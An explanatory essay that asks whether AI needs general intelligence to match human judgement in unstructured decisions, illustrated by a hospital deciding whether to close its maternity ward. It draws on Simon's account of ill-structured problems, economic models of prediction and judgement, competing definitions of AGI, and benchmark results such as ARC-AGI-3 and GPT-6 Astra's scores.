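# Does matching human judgement in unstructured domains require artificial general intelligence?

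## What the claim says: general AI, judgement and unstructured domains

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that would otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or choosing a move in chess. For most of its history, the field produced narrow AI, meaning systems built or trained for one task or a few related tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions vary considerably.

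Many writers hold that narrow AI can take over work with clear goals and plentiful data, but that only a general system could do as well as a person where goals are unclear, data are scarce and no rule settles the answer. The precondition claim is that no AI short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could match human judgement in unstructured domains. An unstructured domain is a field of decisions where nobody has fixed the goals, the options or the tests of success in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) describes the choices that set a firm's long-term course as high-stakes, unstructured, ambiguous and novel. Such choices call for judgement, which means deciding what matters, how much it matters, and what to do when neither rules nor data settle the question.

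A small hospital faces decisions of both kinds. When a patient goes home, the hospital can use records of thousands of earlier patients to estimate the chance that the patient will return within thirty days, and a month later it knows who came back. Suppose it must also decide whether to close its maternity ward. Births have fallen to about one a day, the night shifts are hard to staff, and the next ward is fifty minutes away by road. The aim could be to make births as safe as possible on average, to spare a few families a dangerous journey, to balance the budget, or to keep young people in the town. The best option may also be one the managers haven't considered, such as a midwife-led unit or a rota shared with another hospital. If the precondition claim is right, software short of AGI can estimate the patients' chances of returning but could not decide about the ward as well as a good manager.

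### What current systems are

Most of the current debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers) that learns from enormous amounts of text. In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers each time to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because the text contains the answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces whole answers or courses of action, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a file system, that works in a loop, taking a step, receiving the result and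 choosing the next step until the task ends.

Language models are hard to classify as either narrow or general. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that a model which "only does language" covers so many subjects that the idea of a single domain loses its meaning. The paper instead proposes calling a system narrow, relative to a given setting, if a human must alter it whenever a change in the setting requires a change in its behaviour. Most language models are narrow by that test, because prompt writers and engineers do the adapting. The test also makes narrowness a matter of degree, since a system that needs a hundred interventions is narrower than one that needs ten. *General Decision Models* (2026) uses a looser standard, which is whether a system can adapt across tasks without being retrained for each one, and describes language models as having increasingly general intelligence.

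Jev, a commercial model, turns a written description of a situation into a structured choice. On a benchmark of 11,257 items from 36 datasets, it did best when the text contained the evidence and worse when a decision needed background knowledge or a well-calibrated sense of uncertainty. Its answers take a specialised form but cover a broad range of subjects. The precondition claim sorts all AI into two categories, and Jev, like many of the systems people argue about, fits neither.

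### The argument and three ways to read it

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Decisions in unstructured domains need some ability X.
2. Only a general system has X.
3. Present methods do not produce a general system.

The first two premises imply the precondition claim. Adding the third leads to the prediction that present methods will not match people in these domains. Writers differ over what X is, and the strength of the argument depends on their choice.

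*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) comes closest to giving the argument in full. Roitblat argues that narrow AI has succeeded at well-structured problems such as chess, where a program has a fixed set of moves and a definite test of success, but that many natural problems have neither. When developers apply AI to one of those, a human usually simplifies it first, and the machine's solution to the simplified version may not solve the original. Someone working on climate change, for example, has to decide whether the problem is to take carbon out of the air, put less in, or build flood barriers around Venice. Roitblat counts the ability to frame a problem in this way as part of general intelligence and thinks it will take inventions that nobody has yet made.

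People who accept the precondition claim can mean different things by it. Some make it true by definition. If "AGI" means an AI that handles open-ended problems as well as people do, then any AI that does this is an AGI, and no experiment could show otherwise. Roitblat's definition is similar but does not make the claim true by definition. He requires a general system to cover the full range of human problem solving, including ill-structured problems, so skill at such problems is necessary for AGI. The precondition claim is the converse, that AGI is necessary for the skill. A system that was as good as an experienced manager at deciding the future of hospital wards but hopeless at most other things would not be an AGI by Roitblat's definition, so it would be a counterexample to the precondition claim, at least for that domain.

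The sentence can instead be read as an empirical claim about all AI. It then means that no such counterexample will ever turn up, because whatever lets a system decide well about wards would also give it the rest of human ability. This version is the most interesting and the hardest to establish, since it covers systems that nobody has built. Hunter and Bowen, in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, defend a similar claim about military command. They argue that command depends on abduction, reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, while machine learning depends on induction, and that more data or computing power will not turn induction into abduction. Because they equate machine learning with narrow AI, their conclusion covers future narrow systems as well as current ones.

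A weaker claim is that current methods, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning and bigger models, will not produce human-level judgement in unstructured domains. This forecast could be correct even if some untried narrow design would succeed. It also goes out of date quickly. Roitblat was writing in February 2025 about current and foreseeable models, and the failures of an early-2025 chatbot are poor evidence about a system trained a year and a half later. Those failures are no evidence that a successful system would have to be general.

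"Precondition" means a necessary condition, so the claim does not imply that AGI would be enough. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that it would not be, at least for foreseeing attacks, because a humanlike machine would have a point of view and anything with a point of view can be surprised. That seems right, but it applies to human analysts as well. The argument gives reason to doubt that AGI would end surprise, but it leaves open whether a machine, general or not, could do as well as today's analysts.

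Grisogono (2020), in *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?*, reviews experiments in which volunteers tried to manage simulated worlds full of delays and side effects. Most had some early successes, but unintended consequences followed, and about 90% of the volunteers ended in catastrophic or chronic failure, often while defending a plan that the evidence had already undermined. The other 10% tolerated ambiguity better and kept testing their own ideas. Grisogono accepts something like the precondition claim, describing the AI of 2020 as confined to well-defined domains and AGI as a promising avenue. But "matching human judgement" is a much lower bar if it means matching a typical volunteer rather than one of the successful 10%.

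### Who gives a problem its structure

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, did much to popularise the terms "well structured" and "ill structured". In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) lists six characteristics and calls a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of them. The hospital's two decisions fall at opposite ends of this scale.

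| Mark of a well-structured problem | Scoring readmission risk | Closing the maternity ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A definite test of any solution, which a machine could apply | Compare the scores with who came back | People disagree about what success would be |
| A way to represent the start, the goal and every state between | Patient records and a probability | Goals shift as the discussion goes on |
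| A way to represent the possible moves | Change how much age or diagnosis counts | New options keep appearing |
| A way to represent all the knowledge that the solver can acquire | Mostly in the records | Anything from contracts to winter roads may matter |
| An accurate account of what actions do in the outside world | Scoring by itself changes little | Nobody knows how staff and families will react |
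| All this with a practicable amount of computing and search | Yes | No |

Simon spends most of the paper after this list arguing that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even chess fails several of his tests. The best move exists in principle, but no practicable computation finds it, so a program maximises an approximate score instead. The opponent then replies with something unexpected, which changes the problem. Each move is fairly well structured on its own, though the game as a whole is not.

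Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a budget and a rough number of rooms. At first there is no test for a good design and no list of possible buildings, which might use anything from field stone to ice. The architect starts by recalling that a house needs a floor plan and a structure, then that the structure needs a roof and utilities, and that the heating system needs a target temperature and a coldest night to plan for. By the time the architect designs the heating, it has become an ordinary engineering problem. But the parts may clash, or the architect may not notice that a late decision breaks a requirement an early one met. He found the same pattern in an account of how the British Admiralty designed battleships, where some fourteen departments took the place of one architect's memory.

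From this, Simon sketches a machine with two parts that take turns. One part, a problem solver, works on the current small, well-structured problem. The other recognises familiar features, retrieves relevant knowledge from a very large memory, and changes the problem accordingly. The managers deciding about the ward would work in much the same way: a question about night shifts reminds them of employment rules, and the rules remind them of the neighbouring hospital's rota, which suggests a new option. Simon wrote that problems become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers", and the solver can do much of this preparation itself. He saw no reason to think AI would need a new kind of mechanism to do it.

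Roitblat takes his definition of a well-structured problem from the same paper but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because he thinks humans still do the preparation. He lists many human contributions to a language model (the training data, the network's design, the choice of problem, the prompt) but only one machine contribution, the adjustment of parameters. He also cites a study by Goh and colleagues that compared a language model's diagnoses with physicians'. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, so Roitblat attributes the intelligence that made the difference to the prompt writer.

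Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell had already answered a similar objection. They argued that if all the real work lay in structuring a problem, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem at all. A good diagnostic prompt seems to support them, because somebody writes it once and the model still has to find the diagnosis for each new patient. Their answer is much weaker for the maternity ward, which is a one-off decision. Structuring may be most of the work in such a decision, and Simon himself granted that much problem-solving effort goes into it. Current models do seem to benefit when someone else structures the problem. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) found that AI-generated management decisions scored higher for justification when the ambiguity in the brief was fully resolved than when the brief was highly ambiguous.

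Simon's optimism also depended on components that did not exist in 1973. He noted that no program yet had the very large memory his scheme required, allowed that difficulties might appear once one did, and mostly left language and perception out of the discussion. A language model has roughly that kind of memory and can take a problem stated in ordinary words. Experiments can now test whether that is enough, which was hardly possible when Simon wrote.

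### Prediction and judgement

Economists have defined judgement more narrowly, in a way that allows calculation. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) starts from the textbook model of a decision, in which someone picks an action x whose payoff u(x, θ) depends on θ, a state of the world that is not yet known. Prediction supplies information about θ. The textbook model also assumes that the payoffs are known, but in this paper someone has to discover them through slow, effortful thought, which the paper calls judgement.

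Suppose a safe action pays 50 whatever happens, while a risky action has a 75% chance of paying 100 and a 25% chance of paying −40. The risky action is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (−40) = 65 on average, so the decision-maker chooses it. After thinking harder about the bad outcome, the decision-maker concludes that it is really worth −200. The average falls to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (−200) = 25, so the decision-maker chooses the safe action instead. The choice changed because of the new judgement about the bad outcome, since the predicted chance of success was still 75%.

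More generally, if the safe option has payoff S and the gamble yields R when it succeeds and r when it fails, the gamble is worth taking when its chance of success exceeds (S − r)/(R − r). That threshold is about 64% in the milder case and 83% in the graver one. Judgement determines the payoffs, and therefore the threshold, while prediction estimates whether the chance of success exceeds it. If closing the ward is the gamble, a forecaster can estimate how often an ambulance will arrive too late, but weighing a roadside birth against a year's savings requires judgement.

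The paper's examples are more routine. A bank that suspects a card payment is fraudulent needs to know the odds of fraud, and also what it would lose by offending an honest customer or by paying a thief. A program that reads scans might give a liver mass a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but the physician still has to weigh an invasive examination against waiting.

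The formal model also assumes that the decision-maker does not know at the outset in which states the gamble would pay, which explains why Agrawal and colleagues expected AI to make human judgement more valuable. Suppose there are two equally likely states and, in each, an even chance that the gamble pays 100 rather than −40. Without prediction or judgement, the gamble is worth 30 on average, so the decision-maker takes the safe 50. A perfect prediction of the state does not change that choice, because the payoff in that state is still equally likely to be 100 or −40. Judgement without prediction reveals one time in four that the gamble pays in both states, which raises the average to 62.5. With both prediction and judgement, the average is 75. Prediction therefore adds nothing on its own but adds 12.5 when judgement is already in place. Agrawal and colleagues show that the two remain complements,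 each raising the value of the other, as long as judgement is not too difficult.

The model assumes that machines lack judgement rather than showing it. A footnote says that only humans can do judgement, and the text explains that, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments, there was "no current way" for an AI to work out what people value. That was a reasonable description of 2018, but citing the model today as support for the precondition claim is circular, because the claim is one of the model's assumptions.

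### Where Goldfarb and Lindsay put the line

Goldfarb then applied the distinction to military affairs with Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they sort tasks by how much good data there is and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Defined judgement** | Automation advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation risk (targeting errors) |
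| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence, planning) | Human advantage (strategy, command) |

Readmission scoring belongs at the top left and the maternity ward at the bottom right. The other two boxes also have hospital examples. When a hospital with very different patients adopts the readmission score, the goal is still clear but the data is poor, so the software keeps producing confident scores that may be wrong. Choosing which high-risk patients should get a limited supply of home visits involves plenty of data but an unclear goal, because it is hard to decide who deserves help most.

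Which row a case belongs in depends on whether people can specify the judgement in advance. If a manager can write down which action goes with which prediction, the manager judges once and a machine can apply that judgement to thousands of cases. Some diagnoses allow this because each leads to a clear treatment. But the right treatment for diabetes, depression or hypertension varies with the patient's needs, so a doctor has to judge each case.

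Goldfarb and Lindsay treat strategy and command as human work on both counts. A commander's central task is to define the mission and its limits, including the rules of engagement, and they think AI is little help with the political preferences and moral values this involves. Wartime data are sparse and unreliable, and opponents have good reason to keep them that way. If AI gets good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will change the problem. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) repeats the argument in a peer-reviewed journal and reaches the same conclusion, that reliance on AI makes people more important in war.

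The case is strong for the systems they had in mind, which learned one task from one body of data, but it supports the precondition claim less than it might seem to. "Comparative advantage", in the table's title, is an economist's term for what someone does relatively best, and a person can have a comparative advantage in strategy while being worse at it than the machine. Sparse data hurt people's judgement too. Brenner's example of the danger of relying on the past is the Cuban missile crisis, when American U-2 aircraft did not fly over the island for 38 days. Because the Soviet Union had never placed offensive missiles in such a way before, intelligence analysts concluded that it had placed none in Cuba.

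### When a machine can infer the payoffs

The bottom row of the table depends on the assumption in that 2018 footnote that a machine cannot find out what outcomes are worth to people. But people reveal a great deal about this in what they say and do. A hospital board leaves meeting minutes, budgets, consultation papers and answers to complaints. If it has twice paid for an extra ambulance crew to cut journeys by ten minutes, it has put a rough price on saving ten minutes. A model with access to those records can estimate whether this board would treat a roadside birth as a −40 or a −200. That estimate is a prediction in the economists' sense, because it fills in missing information from available data. Some of what counted as judgement in 2018 has then become prediction.

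The economists have allowed for some of this. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) presents an early draft of the model, in which a decision-maker can learn payoffs from experience and then stop deliberating about them. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), an essay for a general audience, still treats probabilities as a matter for prediction and values as a matter for judgement, but adds that better AI may change which forms of judgement stay scarce.

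*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides judgement into two types. Payoff judgement is knowing which action suits a given state. Opportunity judgement is noticing that there is something to improve, such as the midwife-led unit that nobody had listed. In the paper's model, a worker spots a further improvement with probability γ in each round and stops at the first failure. If each improvement is worth M, the whole process is worth γM/(1 − γ), which is M when γ is 0.5 and 4M when γ is 0.8. A tool that raises M therefore does the most for people who are good at noticing improvements. According to the paper, generative AI "provides aspects of both types of judgment". But the paper also concludes that better tools may make full automation less likely, because automation requires someone to specify judgement beforehand and judgement grows more valuable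 as tools improve.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) still describes goals, values, norms and meanings as no less a human function now than in the Bronze Age. He puts the chance of AGI, meaning a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive area, very close to zero. His reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote that computers "don't give a damn". This objection differs from the economists', because a system might estimate very accurately what a hospital board cares about without caring about anything itself. It bears on the precondition claim only if not caring makes a system choose worse, and Lindsay does not try to show this in his short essay.

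More seriously, there may be no settled payoffs to infer. Past budgets can reflect habit or the influence of whoever lobbied hardest. The obstetricians, the finance director and the families in the outlying villages want different things, and no archive establishes how much each should count. People often work out what a ward is worth to them only while arguing about it. A human manager has no table of payoffs to consult either, but a good one puts together a weighting that the others can accept. The prediction and judgement model does not settle whether a system that is not general could do the same, because it treats payoffs as facts to be discovered.

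Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, distinguishes prediction, evaluation (checking something against a criterion), organisational judgement (deciding which grounds matter and what follows from them) and authorisation (deciding whether the grounds suffice to commit the organisation). The cost of one can fall without the others becoming cheaper. A model could cheaply mark twelve plans for the ward against twenty criteria, and this would be evaluation even if the report read like a committee's considered judgement. Picking the twenty criteria is organisational judgement, and the board's vote is authorisation. Being accountable for that vote is different from deciding well, though *Heavy is the Head*, a blog post on judgement and AI, finds that people who say AI lacks judgement sometimes mean only that it cannot be held to account. The precondition claim concerns the choice of criteria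 and the conclusion that follows from them, so a model's success at marking the plans would not refute it, and the board's insistence on a human signature would not confirm it.

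## What AGI is taken to mean and how it is tested

People have meant different things by AGI, and the claim that it is a precondition for matching human judgement changes with the meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that would rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed and could replace a person in almost any operation that needs intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book, published in 2007, put more weight on learning. Its AGI would also learn to solve problems that it knew nothing about when it was built.

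Definitions of AGI still differ on whether the standard should be what a system can already do or how well it learns to do something new. The same system can pass a test of existing abilities and fail a test of learning.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the most mathematical definition in 2007. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the phrase into a sum:

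Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any computable world that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of noughts and crosses. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler ones more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

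Complex environments therefore hardly affect the total score. A simulation of a real hospital and its town would surely need many thousands of bits, so an agent could be hopeless at running hospitals and lose almost nothing. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites Legg and Hutter's admission that practical problems stand between the definition and a usable test. It adds that no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. That rules out a perfect score, but the formula is for ranking agents and doesn't set a pass mark.

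### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Business Standard article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into two requirements. The system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do the work without a person directing each step.

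The test results of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, are an example of evidence for the second requirement. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete workflows with many steps.

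It is hard to judge from such figures whether a system meets the standard of "most economically valuable work". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the charter does not specify the boundaries of an occupation, or the quality, supervision, cost and time that a fair comparison should allow. On that analysis, no one can apply the charter's definition until there is evidence of machines actually replacing labour. Goldfeder and colleagues object that an evaluator would have to test systems against an ever-growing list of tasks. Which work counts as economically valuable may also change, because the price of work tends to fall when machines can do it cheaply.

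### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework (2023) grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Performance runs from Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person) through Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so a chess program can be Superhuman but narrow. According to Aguilera Briones, the framework classed leading language models as Emerging AGI, and no public system had yet reached Competent AGI, the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. The evidence for this dates from 2025 or earlier.

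The second attempt, by Burnell and colleagues in March 2026, breaks general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a habitual response

Problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others, complete the list.

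Evaluators would give a system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks and tools to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real settings, and one below the median on any of them to struggle in at least some settings.

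Burnell and colleagues profile three imaginary systems and no real one, because many of the necessary tests did not exist. They found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Metacognition includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and social cognition includes understanding other people. Both matter a great deal when a hospital board argues about closing a ward, so the abilities closest to judgement were among the hardest to measure. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers still have to establish how much a weakness in any one faculty matters in practice.

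### An AGI score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored real systems against their definition, which requires an AGI to have at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. They based the scoring on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on ability tests. They adapted ten of the theory's broad groups of mental abilities for machines, each worth 10% of the total score.

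| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry and calculus problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip under awkward constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
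| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses of a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape in the mind | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Hearing whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a single signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has what researchers call a jagged profile, meaning that it is very good at some tasks but weak at others that people find easy. It got full marks in mathematics but could not retain new information from one conversation to the next.

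Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score tests for the cognitive abilities of an educated individual and leaves out economic value and physical skill. Profit is a poor test of AGI because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. Even so, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered $100 billion in profit as a mark of AGI. A score of 100% is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of every tested ability, which many people with degrees don't have.

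Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition lists scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the 57% is best read as a record of mid-2025. One of GPT-5's zeros was for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from simple right-or-wrong feedback. The ARC-AGI-3 games also depend largely on inferring unstated rules, and GPT-6 Astra did extremely well at them a year later.

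### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The total of 57% is an average, so a point for mathematics counts as much as a point for memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that averaging is the wrong way to combine abilities that depend on one another. On this view, a system that cannot remember anything new is not general, however good it is at calculus.

The geometric mean treats the same scores more severely. To find it, multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root:

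(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 10 for long-term storage, its average would have risen only from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from zero to about 49%.

Fourati places both calculations in one family, the generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

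With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average of the ten scores. As p falls, low scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest of the ten scores as p falls without limit. Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of the formula's values between p = −1 and p = 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%.

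The 24% depends on some arbitrary choices. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to stop zeros from flattening the curve, but no measurement of GPT-5 could settle what that floor should be. With Fourati's floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% on the scores in the table (Fourati, who started from an earlier total of 58%, reports 16%). A floor of one hundredth would make the mean 39%, and a floor of one trillionth would make it 4%.

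A score also depends on how the test divides up abilities. When Fourati uses geometric means within the ten abilities, GPT-5's auditory score drops from about 60% to almost nothing, because the model scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart, despite full marks for speech recognition. Its score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. Someone who wanted a low score could get one by dividing the abilities finely enough to find a zero.

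Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer to this range than 58% is. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities and need not agree. Fourati also appeals to the finding that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. But that is a correlation among people, who all have the same sort of brain, so it doesn't establish that a machine without a sense of rhythm must reason badly.

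Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to cover a weakness. For instance, a model that can't store memories can reread a very long transcript each time. They consider this expensive and expect it to fail on work that builds up context over days or weeks.

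How much a strength can make up for a weakness seems to depend on the job. A hospital manager who forgot every meeting overnight would have great trouble leading six months of talks about a maternity ward, though good notes would help, while a deaf manager could lead them perfectly well. No single value of p fits both cases, so the profile is more informative than any of the totals.

### Learning new skills: the ARC-AGI tests

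In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than as the sum of what it can do. His definition takes into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from the old. If two programs play a game equally well but one needed ten rounds of practice and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. More practice can therefore raise a system's skill without raising its intelligence.

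Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around this idea, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs them. The first two versions consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the third version as the first major change of format since 2019, because it replaces the puzzles with interactive games.

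An ARC-AGI-3 game is shown on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions. The player has to explore, form a model of how the game works, discover what counts as winning, and plan a way to win. Later levels recombine the mechanics of earlier ones in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the benchmark, lists 25 public games with 183 levels in total, 55 semi-private games for official evaluations, and 55 private games for competitions.

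The score rewards a player for finishing levels in few moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, uses an action count because it captures how much experience a player needed and how many risks it took, and because it lets people and machines be compared directly. For each completed level, the scorer compares the player's action count with a human baseline. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a player who takes twice as many as the baseline gets about a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. Restarting a level also counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains.

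To set the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. Because this excludes those who gave up, the standard is somewhat tougher than the typical participant's performance.

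In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports two sets of results on the semi-private games, each from a different harness, the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and inputs. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and keeps only the notes the model writes between moves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for Astra.

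| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
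| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation found that once a leading model works out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra played efficiently partly by inventing a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves had to come next.

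The right harness depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember what they had just been thinking. Burnell and colleagues argue that if a better harness raises the score, the "intelligence" belongs to the whole system, as it would if a person scored higher with a calculator. They advise giving people and machines the same tools. A third set-up, PRO-LONG, goes against this advice by letting Astra write and run its own programs, such as a maze solver, when the human players did not even have a scratch pad.

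The 99.9% run compares less favourably with humans on cost. It cost about $340 per game, while each game a human participant attempted cost roughly $13 before bonuses.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The goals matter most for the precondition claim. An ARC-AGI-3 player isn't told the goal, but the designer has fixed one, and the game registers when the player reaches it. In Simon's terms, there is a definite test of success that the player can't see at first. The managers deciding about the maternity ward have no such test to discover. Astra's result is strong evidence that an AI can find structure somebody has hidden, but much weaker evidence that it can supply structure where there is none.

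### September 2026: has AGI arrived?

When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Earlier in the year he had put himself at "70 to 80% there". He was less definite when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and replied that the term no longer triggered provisions in the company's agreement with Microsoft, as it once had. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) reports that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have achieved AGI.

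Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, went further and announced that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he credited Astra with the achievement and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train it. In March he had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI existed, though Kahn (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that the term has no agreed definition. Huang's modest standard in March was an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

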